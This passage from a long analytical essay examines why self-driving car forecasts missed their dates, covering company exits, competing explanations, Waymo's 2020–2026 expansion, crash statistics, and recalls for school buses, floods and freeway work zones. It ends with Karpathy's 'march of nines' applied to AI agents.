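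Lyft followed in April 2021. It sold its self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million, with only $200 million paid upfront, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lyft to sell autonomous-driving unit in $550-million Toyota deal* (2021). Lyft expected the sale to save it $100 million a year and let it report an adjusted profit one quarter sooner.

In October 2022, Argo AI's main shareholders, Ford and Volkswagen, closed the company, which had 2,000 employees. Ford wrote down its investment by $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless vehicles at scale were "a long way off" (Fortune, 2022). He told investors that companies had put an estimated $100 billion or more into the technology and that nobody had yet found a profitable business at scale (MarketBeat, *Ford Motor Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*). Ford moved several hundred of Argo's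 engineers to work on driver assistance.

None of these companies called driverless cars impossible. Uber's deal guaranteed that Aurora's cars would run on its network, and Lyft still planned to let customers hail other companies' driverless cars in 2023. They left because the cars were taking too long and costing too much. The long tail is one of at least six explanations for the delay, and they lead to different predictions.

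| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The long tail | Good demonstrations early on, then varied failures that seldom repeat |
| Immature perception and weak generalization | Failures in ordinary scenes, and a jump when better models arrive |
| High costs and scarce money | The best-funded developer is on time |
| Regulation and liability | Driverless service succeeds earlier in permissive states such as Arizona |
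| Promotional incentives | Companies' private estimates are later than their public ones |
| Vague targets | People dispute whether a forecast failed at all |

### Ordinary failures and rare ones

Good early demonstrations are weak evidence for the long tail, because they are easy to produce under almost any of these explanations. Robohub's *Waymo is first, but is Cruise second, and how can you tell?* (2018) pointed out that most teams had a car doing demonstration runs within a year. Kyle Vogt, the head of Cruise, told Reuters that ten engineers could get a car to drive around the block but that a commercial product was "about 10,000 times harder" (Carrier Management, 2018). Companies could also prepare the route. Amir Efrati wrote in The Information in 2018 that before some journalists came to see its cars in 2017, Cruise trimmed at least one bush so that the cars wouldn't swerve to avoid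 it.

*Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017) described leaked figures showing that Uber's safety drivers took over once every 0.8 miles. Uber was testing about 20,000 miles a week, which meant roughly 25,000 takeovers a week. About a hundred of those prevented a serious accident. Uber therefore had many failures to work on without waiting for rare ones.

Three years later, after Uber had spent around $2.5 billion, its car still couldn't go more than half a mile without a problem, according to The Information. A manager in the unit wrote to Uber's chief executive that the car "struggles with simple routes and simple maneuvers". It couldn't manage the one-mile trip between the unit's two Pittsburgh offices, according to Gizmodo Australia. The software leaders said they had stopped trying because automating that route wouldn't help on others. If so, their fixes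 for one street didn't carry over to the next.

Cruise was much further ahead, but in 2018 its cars also failed in common situations. They stopped beside rows of parked motorcycles because they couldn't tell whether the motorcycles were moving. They braked for bicycles that weren't there and sometimes failed to recognize pedestrians. They had trouble with construction zones and with two-way streets only wide enough for one car, and they avoided some intersections because the traffic lights were too faint. In December 2017, a Cruise car was changing lanes when the minivan ahead slowed down, so the car moved back into its old lane and collided with a motorcycle.

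Waymo, the leader, also had difficulty with normal driving. In August 2018, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Have Trouble With Basic Driving Tasks*, its vans around Phoenix had trouble merging into heavy traffic and making many unprotected left turns, where a car must cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Waymo replied that such turns are inherently dangerous and that UPS advises its drivers against them. That is a fair defence of a cautious car, but left turns are a common part of driving.

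Immature perception and planning are therefore a better explanation than the long tail for why Uber and GM missed their target dates in 2019. Rare situations were not yet either company's main problem.

Weak generalization and the long tail are closely related, though, because a system that generalizes worse faces more kinds of surprise. The length of the tail therefore depends partly on the software. Koopman assumed that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise when he argued that a developer could test for a billion miles without much improvement. Cruise seems to have worked roughly that way, because its programmers wrote rules for traffic scenarios one by one. It was planning to test in New York, where the streets and driving customs were so different that much of what its cars had learned in San Francisco might not carry over.

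By 2020, Waymo's cars could handle ordinary suburban driving well enough to run without safety drivers, and the long tail better explains the delay for cars at that stage. *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* (August 2023), by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, lists failures that look more like a tail. One driverless car got stuck in wet concrete, and about ten others stalled in a busy street when they lost contact with their control centre. But these are anecdotes, and the loss of contact was a communications fault that had little to do with unusual road scenes. Showing that failures seldom repeat would require a count of each kind, which a list of news stories can't provide.

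The predicted jump is also hard to find. Waymo's gain in miles per disengagement in 2020 did not last. Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, who ran the driverless-truck company Starsky Robotics, wrote in 2020 that the breakthroughs everyone was waiting for had not come. Ford was still waiting for them in 2022, when Farley said neural networks would have to learn to drive more safely than a human in complicated cities. The lack of a jump by 2022 is consistent with a long tail of edge cases, but also with the possibility that the models were immature and better ones had not yet arrived.

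### Money

Waymo, the best-funded developer, did come first. Google was spending more than $1 billion a year on it when Uber was spending about $240 million, according to FreightWaves' *Uber planned on running 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019*. But Waymo still missed Urmson's date and grew far more slowly than it had planned. Cruise had $5 billion in commitments from SoftBank and Honda in 2018 and also missed its planned 2019 launch.

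Ford still had $32 billion in cash when it closed Argo, and its finance chief, John Lawler, told investors that it was "not capital constrained". He expected a meaningful driverless business to be more than five years away and driver assistance to pay off sooner. Doug Field, who led Ford's technology, thought skilled engineers were scarcer than money.

Smaller companies had to quit when they could no longer raise money. Starsky closed after a $20 million funding round collapsed in November 2019. Argo couldn't attract new investors, according to Courthouse News' *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss*. But investors had become reluctant partly because the cars were late, so the shortage of money was as much a result of the delay as a cause.

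Once driverless taxis worked, they still spread slowly, partly because of costs that would exist even if every edge case disappeared. Field said that manufacturers couldn't make the laser and radar sensors at high volumes or affordable prices. Farley said that a taxi company would need depots, detailed maps, a large fleet, and human drivers for days when the weather kept the driverless cars off the road.

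### Regulation and liability

Driverless taxis opened to the public in Arizona in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022, as we would expect if regulation caused the delay. But Waymo chose the Phoenix suburbs partly because driving there is easier, so the order of the launches doesn't show how much of Arizona's lead came from lenient rules and how much from wide, quiet streets.

Other evidence suggests that the rules were not the main obstacle. Arizona already allowed cars with nobody at the wheel in 2018, but Waymo rarely ran them that way, and only on limited streets, according to Robohub's *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* (2018). In October 2018, at most fourteen months before its planned launch in San Francisco, Cruise had not applied for the permits it would need to carry passengers without a driver, so regulators could not yet have been delaying them. Cruise opened to the public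 first in San Francisco and later in Phoenix and Austin, according to *The Economist*, quoted in *Beyond the hype*.

California's rules mattered more once the cars worked. Fortune (2023) reported that Cruise opened its service in February 2022 but couldn't charge fares until June, and that regulators then limited its cars to 30 miles per hour. *Autonomous cars are free to roll in San Francisco* (Oreskovic, 2023) reported that in August 2023 the state let Cruise and Waymo carry paying passengers around San Francisco like any other taxi service. Regulation can therefore explain at most eighteen months of slower growth in one city, after GM had already missed its target date by more than two years.

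The effect of liability is harder to assess, because companies seldom say which plans their lawyers stopped. The death in Tempe kept Uber's cars off the road for months, even though Arizona's rules were permissive. But that delay began with a failure of the car's software.

### Public promises and private estimates

Cruise fits the promotional explanation well. In September 2018 Vogt said the company was "on track" for its 2019 launch. A GM source told Reuters that "Nothing is on schedule", and a former employee said Cruise's leaders had acknowledged internally in 2016 that they faced a decade-long challenge. The Information's source, who had direct knowledge of the technology, also expected the cars to take about ten years to come into wide use in major cities. These sources are unnamed, and some had left the company, but their accounts agree with one another and with what happened.

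The investors' contracts are firmer evidence, because they protected against a delay that GM was publicly ruling out. SoftBank had agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, but would pay more than half of it only when Cruise could deploy driverless vehicles commercially. Honda planned to spread its $2.8 billion over twelve years, with most of it due after the 2019 deadline.

Court documents show that in 2016 Uber was forecasting 13,000 self-driving vehicles by 2019, and that four months later it raised the forecast to more than 75,000. Mind Matters' *Even Uber didn't believe in Uber's self-driving taxis* (2019) reports that Uber gave these forecasts in both public and private presentations. As the title suggests, even an internal forecast may not be sincere, since a manager may be using it to win a budget.

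In a 2019 filing to sell shares to the public, Uber predicted a long period of "hybrid autonomy" in which it would still rely on human drivers (Axios, *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks*, 2019). Companies have good legal reasons to be careful in securities filings. But the filing doesn't show what Uber believed in 2016, because three years had passed and one of its self-driving cars had killed someone.

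Promotion also doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell were wrong. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* accepts that researchers have selfish reasons to hype their field, but argues that their confidence also comes from having proved sceptics wrong before. Promotional incentives explain why companies announced such early dates and why an executive with a later estimate might keep it quiet, but not why the cars needed the extra years.

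### Disputes about what counts

People argued about whether the forecasts had failed. After California's decision in August 2023, an optimist posted that the world had got its self-driving cars "slightly late". Marcus replied that there were still no truly self-driving cars, because every car had a safety driver or a remote helper.

Similar arguments continued when Tesla launched its taxi service in Austin in June 2025. Only invited riders could hail a car, and many of them were prominent Tesla fans. In a bet on the prediction market Polymarket, the launch would count only if Tesla opened the service to all Austin residents. Traders put the chance of that happening in July at less than one in three, according to Fortune (2025).

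Whether nine of the thirteen forecasts set out earlier came true depends on how their targets are interpreted, so vague targets affect how inaccurate the forecasters look. The other four, including GM's forecast that it would open its service in 2019, failed under every interpretation.

### Combining the explanations

The causes of the delay differed by company. Two are enough to explain why GM missed its 2019 launch date: its cars couldn't yet handle ordinary city driving, and it had strong reasons to announce an early launch. Uber had the same weaknesses and also faced a fatal crash and impatient investors. Ford decided that the business was too far off, given the remaining technical work and the cost of running a taxi fleet.

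The long tail and high costs are the best remaining explanations for Waymo's slow growth after 2020. Outsiders can't easily separate the two, because a developer that keeps finding new problems also has to keep paying engineers, mappers and remote staff. Attributing the whole delay to the long tail wrongly implies that most of the industry had solved ordinary driving by 2018.

### Post-mortems by an economist and an engineer

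John Quiggin, an Australian economist, had written enthusiastic blog posts about self-driving cars. In December 2021 he published *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles*, in which he called his enthusiasm "massively premature" and tried to work out where he had gone wrong.

He had argued for years that computing was advancing quickly while transport had stagnated. When self-driving vehicles succeeded in desert trials, he concluded that computing had finally brought progress to transport. He made far too much of this exception to his argument, because the vehicles had solved only the easiest part of the problem.

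He also wanted the cars to exist. He had never liked driving, and he was approaching the age at which a self-driving car would be most useful. He tended to defend his positions stubbornly, and many of his readers had told him at the time that he was too early.

His readers suggested other mistakes. One argued that machine learning had advanced so fast partly because researchers had become good at finding problems that suited it, so its success with images and text was weak evidence of how well it would drive. Another thought he had listened to famous technologists instead of experienced engineers. That reader also said a contact at an established carmaker had told him in 2018 to expect something close to Level 3 in the 2019 models, but that the cars had arrived with only better driver assistance.

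Quiggin had no shares or launch to promote, so his case shows that outsiders, like the companies, can mistake a good demonstration for a nearly finished product. He and his readers may then have become too pessimistic. Waymo had been carrying passengers without drivers for fourteen months when he wrote, yet one reader predicted that weak AI would continue to make self-driving cars "not happen".

Seltz-Axmacher, an industry insider, wrote his account when Starsky closed. In a passage quoted by The Robot Report, he argued that as a model improves, new edge cases become harder to find and further improvement requires more accurate data, so costs rise exponentially. His account of the long tail resembles the model in which each additional nine of reliability takes many more test miles.

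He thought the delay had other causes besides the tail. He complained of teams that worked at a "professorial pace", a lack of deployment milestones and the absence of a business model for robotaxis, according to Gizmodo Australia. He thought the biggest problem was that supervised machine learning, which learns from labelled examples, fell short of the hype. He mainly blamed timing for Starsky's own failure, as FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics ends remote truck experiment, shuts down operations* reported, and he still believed that its approach had been right. As a founder, he had a reason to prefer that explanation, but his account of rising costs doesn't depend on it.

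### A known problem that forecasters underweighted

By 2017, Google's car team, Brooks and Musk had all publicly warned about the long tail. In a 2016 interview, Marcus said self-driving cars did well in clear weather in Palo Alto but might be confused by a parade, because they had little data on parades and couldn't reason about one.

In October 2017, fourteen months after promising a high-volume driverless car for 2021, Ford drew attention on its media site to an essay by Bryan Salesky, the chief executive of its partner Argo. In *A Decade after DARPA*, Salesky wrote that anyone who expected driverless cars to be everywhere within a few years was "not well connected to the state of the art", as Jalopnik's *Ford-Backed Startup Calls Out Practically Everyone For Overhyping Self-Driving Cars* reported. His warning was about widespread use, so it didn't strictly contradict Ford's date, but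 it should have made people doubt that date.

People who described the tail usually didn't estimate how much time it would add. Musk described the problem and then allowed two years for it. Sacha Arnoud, an engineering director at Waymo, did offer a figure in a talk at MIT. He said that a team that is 90 percent done still has 90 percent to go, and that finishing requires ten times the capabilities, people and sensor quality.

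The Information took this to mean that the last 10 percent of the work takes ten times as much effort as the first 90 percent. Google started in 2009 and had completed ten difficult 100-mile routes by 2010. If that was the first 90 percent and the team had stayed the same size, the rest would have taken until about 2020 or later. The team grew a great deal, so the match with Waymo's opening date is partly luck. But the calculation still gives a wait of about a decade, as did the private estimate at Cruise in 2016, when the companies were announcing dates three to five years away.

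## 2020 to 2026: Driverless taxis, their safety record and their rare failures

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in one Phoenix suburb in October 2020. By November 2026, its cars were making more than half a million trips a week, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). That month, California barred the cars from every freeway in the state because they kept driving into roadworks.

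Most of Waymo's expansion came in 2026. It was in five major cities at the end of 2025. In September 2026 it began opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the total to 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). By mid-November it was in 15 cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In his mid-year scoring, Brooks had assumed ten for the whole of 2026.

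Recall filings give a good count of the fleet, because Waymo owns all its cars and must tell the regulator how many of them a fault affects. It reported 3,067 cars capable of driverless operation in late 2025 and 3,791 in April 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 4,488 by November 2026. These totals may include cars that weren't carrying passengers, which could explain why the 2025 total is so much higher than the outside estimate of 1,836 for August that year. The fleet grew by almost half in a year, but Waymo still has only one car for every 18 in the agreements it signed in 2018.

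### Crashes compared with human drivers

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 comparing the company's driverless cars with human drivers. It covered 56.7 million miles that the cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. The researchers based their human benchmark on police crash records for the same areas, weighted it towards the streets where Waymo drives most, and corrected it for injury crashes not reported to the police.

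Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the benchmark, and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists. The biggest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96 percent less common, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85 percent less common, but there were so few of them that this figure is much less certain. By September 2026, Waymo was claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers.

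Everyone on Kusano's team worked for Waymo, which is a reason for care, but outsiders can check the crash counts because federal rules require the company to report them. The choice of benchmark matters more, because it is an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers in old cars. That is the right comparison for public health, but beating it doesn't show that a Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

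The comparison also covers only ordinary streets and ends ten months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, so it does not apply to the freeway failures of 2026.

The 56.7 million miles are also too few to show that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a fleet exactly as deadly would have had a better than even chance of driving it without a death. The injury data make a lower death rate likely, because most fatal crashes are of kinds that the cars have nearly eliminated. But a rare failure could be unusually deadly, and we couldn't tell that in advance from the injury data.

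In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and both NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### Tesla and the Chinese services

By November 2026 Tesla was running taxis without drivers in several cities in Texas and Florida, after starting in Austin with an employee in the front passenger seat. Its cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's also use radar and laser scanners. Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's driving software from 2017 to 2022, thinks Tesla's approach will scale better. Cheaper cars would make a large fleet less expensive, but they would still have to handle the same rare situations with fewer kinds of sensor.

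In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported giving 250,000 fully driverless rides in one week in October 2025, about as many as Waymo gave each week that spring. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in several Chinese cities, and WeRide runs them in Abu Dhabi as well. Several companies using different technology have therefore reached a stage of driverless service that none had reached in 2019. The public evidence on safety and rare failures is much better for Waymo than for the others, partly because American regulators publish its recall reports.

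### Cruise's crash and closure

Cruise, Waymo's closest American rival, shut down after its worst failure. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to get out of the traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

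Pulling over is right after most minor collisions, because a car stopped in a live lane is a hazard. Here it was disastrous because the woman was under the car. The crash fits Koopman's description of the hardest edge cases, because a pedestrian, a collision and a manoeuvre to the kerb are each familiar but were dangerous in combination. It also shows the limits of remote assistance, since the car began moving before a remote operator could have understood the scene.

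Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits over both the crash and the company's conduct afterward. State officials accused Cruise of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and Kyle Vogt resigned as chief executive in November.

Cruise had been running about 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 in Texas and Arizona, and investors had once valued it at $30 billion. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis and moved what was left of the company into driver assistance. GM cited the time and money needed to expand, along with growing competition. One edge case had led to Cruise losing its permits and much of its credibility while GM was still funding it and getting little revenue in return, but it was not the only reason the company closed.

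### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and disabled traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars still sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go. Each request was reasonable, and on a normal day a worker would have answered it quickly, but during the outage so many came in at once that the cars had to wait.

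Koopman's advice to plan remote staffing for surges applies directly to this problem. Test driving is also bad at finding this kind of rare failure. A single test car could get through a hundred dead traffic lights without trouble, because the failure appears only when hundreds of cars need help in the same hour.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars could do this, but in the autumn of 2025 they began to stop or slow for the bus and then drive on too early.

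Waymo gave the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company's software has features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features had not caused this problem before. But a software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved out of the way.

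The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued past the stop arm. Waymo said it saw these events becoming more frequent in its monitoring in September or October. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped bus. Waymo's engineers found the fault that month and wrote a fix, which reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the period. It filed the recall on 10 December.

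The violations continued. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that school officials recorded 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March.

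NHTSA's query is not a finding that the fix failed, and "a majority" is hard to interpret without the total, which NHTSA has not published. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the repair, and the new query came almost a year later. If the incidents after the repair were spread evenly over that year, a bare majority would mean the weekly rate fell by about four fifths. If nearly all of them happened before March, the rate may hardly have changed at first. Either way, the repair plainly did not fix the whole problem, although Waymo had told NHTSA that the repair dealt with it.

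The school-bus case is a poor example of the long tail in the strict sense, since buses stop for children every school day. The original fault was a regression, in which an update to one part of the software broke behaviour that had worked before. Koopman saw this risk in frequent software updates. A developer could find every rare situation on the road and still face new failures of this kind as long as it keeps changing the software.

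### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its sensors detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but still drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said all 3,791 of its driverless cars had the same fault when driving on faster roads.

The perception software worked correctly, and the error was in what the car did next. The same day, Waymo shrank the cars' operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding while its engineers worked on a permanent fix. Such a restriction can protect passengers within hours, but only where the company correctly predicts flooding.

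### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, at first around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Staff and guests had been taking them for more than a year. The company had also tested its cars over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. Freeway travel halved the time of some journeys.

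Five months later, the cars began driving into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account. One car in Phoenix passed a ramp closure sign and entered a planned construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put "operational mitigations" in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognize the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

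Elliot Slade was a passenger during one of these incidents on Highway 101. He said in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* that the car tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and immediately sped up, while a highway patrol car chased it and an officer shouted at it to stop.

Waymo halted driverless freeway trips on 19 May and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. New software was meant to recognize roadworks better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, while the last cars were still receiving the software. Popa dates the return of freeway rides to late July.

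In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety engineer Koopman compared the case with the floods and the school buses. Each time, he wrote, Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and then had further incidents. He asked why anyone should believe that the next fix would work. His complaint that Waymo issued recalls only after many events and prominent news stories fits the floods less well than the other two cases. Waymo's flood filing lists a single event, restrictions on the same day and a decision to recall four days later.

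His doubt about the next fix proved justified on the freeways. According to Rivers's account of the new recall, there were eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo drove onto the shoulder of Interstate 280 in San Francisco to try to overtake highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo updated its software that day to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had coned off, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

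California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways from 11 November, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban lasts until Waymo gives the department enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. When the ban became public on 17 November, Waymo also stopped freeway rides everywhere else. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its taxis kept running on other streets, and Waymo planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained person in the car.

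Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One covers the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a repair at the end of the month. The other covers police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November.

| Recall filed | Fault | Cars | Remedy |
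|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drives on before a school bus has finished | 3,067 | Software, completed 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slows for deep floodwater but doesn't stop | 3,791 | Weather and map restrictions at first |
| June 2026 | Enters freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software, completed 29 June |
| November 2026 | Enters closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeways off limits, repair in development |
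| November 2026 | Fails to stay stopped for an officer's signals | 4,488 | Software, completed 6 November |

There were two freeway recalls, which is why some news stories report 3,871 cars and others 4,488. The June recall covered only cars that could drive on freeways without a driver, and the November recall covered the whole fleet.

Construction zones are common, and they have given self-driving cars trouble since 1995. Waymo's cars must be handling most of them well by now, or there would be far more than a few dozen reports of failures. The remaining failures come from particular arrangements of signs, cones and traffic that the software gets wrong.

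### How often a large fleet meets a rare situation

An American who drives 13,000 miles a year would encounter a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles about once every 770 years. Waymo's fleet makes half a million trips a week. If each trip involves eight miles of driving, including the empty miles between passengers, the fleet covers 4 million miles a week and encounters the same situation about every two and a half weeks. The eight miles is an assumption, but the interval would still be only four weeks at five miles per trip, and it would be twelve days at twelve miles.

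| Situation occurs once in | One driver meets it every | Waymo's fleet meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 77 years | 4 times a week |
| 10 million miles | 770 years | Every two and a half weeks |
| 100 million miles | 7,700 years | Twice a year |
| 1 billion miles | 77,000 years | Every five years |

Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, made the same point in an interview in early 2025. He said that Waymo's fleet encounters situations every week or month that a driver might encounter once in a lifetime, and that the long tail dominates the work at that scale.

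The eight closed-lane incidents in October and November occurred over 37 days, a rate of about one for every 2.6 million miles the fleet drove, or one in 200 years for an ordinary driver. The rate per freeway mile must have been considerably higher, because most of the fleet's driving was on other streets. Even so, an individual driver with that record would never have come to the attention of the police, while the fleet did in five weeks.

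A growing fleet also makes the long tail look worse than it is. If mileage doubles while the failure rate per mile stays the same, incidents double, and so do videos of them. The number of news stories therefore can't show whether the cars are getting better or worse.

### Why a good average and a persistent tail can both be true

A crash rate counts all kinds of failure together, so a driverless car can have a much lower rate than human drivers while failing in new ways. Suppose human drivers cause 77 injuries per 100 million miles, as in the RAND calculations, mainly through speeding, drinking, tiredness and inattention. If a driverless car prevented all of those injuries but caused 10 others over the same distance, in ways that no attentive person would, it would still reduce injuries by 87 percent. Each of those 10 injuries would look bizarre in an accurate news report.

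Most of the incidents behind the recalls don't appear in the crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions from the original school-bus fault or the November closed-lane incidents. But 11 entries into closed lanes are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if the entries were independent of one another, the absence of a collision is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a collision risk as high as 24 percent per entry. Construction workers have good reason to want the entries to stop without waiting for the crash rate to show a problem.

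The entries weren't independent, either. Of the 24 that Waymo reported in April, May, October and November, at least 15 happened on three days. All its cars run much the same software, so when one misreads a closure, the next may well make the same mistake. Human drivers make more mistakes, but one driver's mistake doesn't make the driver behind much more likely to repeat it. The RAND calculations treated each mile as independent of the rest, which is a poor assumption when many cars in a fleet meet the same confusing closure.

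Shared software also lets Waymo install a working repair on every car within two weeks, while nobody can retrain 200 million drivers that quickly. This advantage depends on the repair being right, and the school-bus and freeway cases count against Waymo mainly because the problem came back in both.

### Whether self-driving is "solved"

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in a 2025 interview that a car either needs a human driver behind the wheel or it doesn't, and "everything else is nuance." Waymo met that test in part of one suburb in 2020 and has since met it in large parts of 15 cities. Dolgov declined to give a date when asked about cars that can drive anywhere in any conditions. He said the real challenge was building confidence that the technology could manage every situation reliably.

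In October 2025 Karpathy said that self-driving was "not even near done", because to him "done" means self-driving on such a scale that people no longer need a driving licence. Urmson set the same standard in 2015 when he talked about his son. In about 2014 Karpathy took a Waymo ride that he remembered as perfect, and he concluded that the product was close. It took most of another decade, and he now distrusts demonstrations of any kind.

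He gave two other reasons. Waymo had very few cars, he said, because they were not yet economical. He also said that the companies had largely moved the human to an office, where passengers can't see him, rather than removed him. He admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system, and the later figure of one remote assistant for about 43 cars suggests that people are much less involved than he implied. But the power cut showed that the service still can't work properly without them when many cars need help at once.

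Other sceptics argue that if the technology were finished, Alphabet would build tens of thousands of cars with its own money and would not sell shares in Waymo to outside investors. The share sales are weak evidence, because companies share the cost of expansion for many reasons, including to put a market price on their employees' shares. The size of the fleet was stronger evidence in 2025, when there were about 2,000 cars, than it is now, when there are 4,488. But the fleet is still tiny for a country with more than 200 million drivers, which could be because the cars cost too much, because each new district takes a lot of engineering, or both.

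Much of the dispute is about definitions, as it was with the forecasts of a decade ago. A passenger in Phoenix can cross town in a driverless car that is, judging by the evidence on injuries, considerably safer than one driven by a human. People in Cambridgeport don't have that option, and passengers in San Francisco can no longer take a driverless car on the freeway to the airport.

The underlying factual disagreement is about how much work each new place or type of road will take. Waymo went from five cities to 15 in under a year, which is evidence against the idea that engineers must hand-tune the software to every street. But its freeway service suggests that a new type of road can still take a lot of work. The service had to stop twice in its first year, even though freeways have no pedestrians and few junctions and the cars had covered millions of test miles. To settle the question,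 outsiders would need the number of incidents of each kind per million miles, before and after each repair.

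## 2023 to 2026: The argument that general-purpose AI will meet the same tail

Andrej Karpathy's remark that self-driving was "not even near done" came in an October 2025 interview about AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked him why agents would need another decade before anyone would give them an intern's work. In the interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy says that many of his intuitions about AI come from his five years working on Tesla's cars. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do any economically valuable task as well as a person.

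### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy's perfect Waymo ride in about 2014 was weak evidence that the car was reliable, because a car that failed on one ride in ten would probably have given him a perfect ride too. He now counts a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time as the first nine, and says each further nine takes the same amount of work. In his roughly five years at Tesla, his team went through "maybe three nines or two nines".

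That is one nine every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time would reach 99.999 percent in seven to ten years, which is close to Karpathy's decade. He based his estimate instead on the abilities that agents lacked in 2025, such as remembering what a user had told them, and on about 15 years of seeing how AI predictions turned out. "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me," he said. His time at Tesla reinforced the estimate, but someone could reject the march of nines and still expect agents to take ten years.

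Karpathy thinks some products don't have to go through all the nines. In his view, the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failure would do too much harm. He puts production software in that group along with driving, because a mistake in it can leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, and he calls the possible damage "almost unbounded". He exempts "vibe coding", in which a person has an AI write a program and barely looks at the code.

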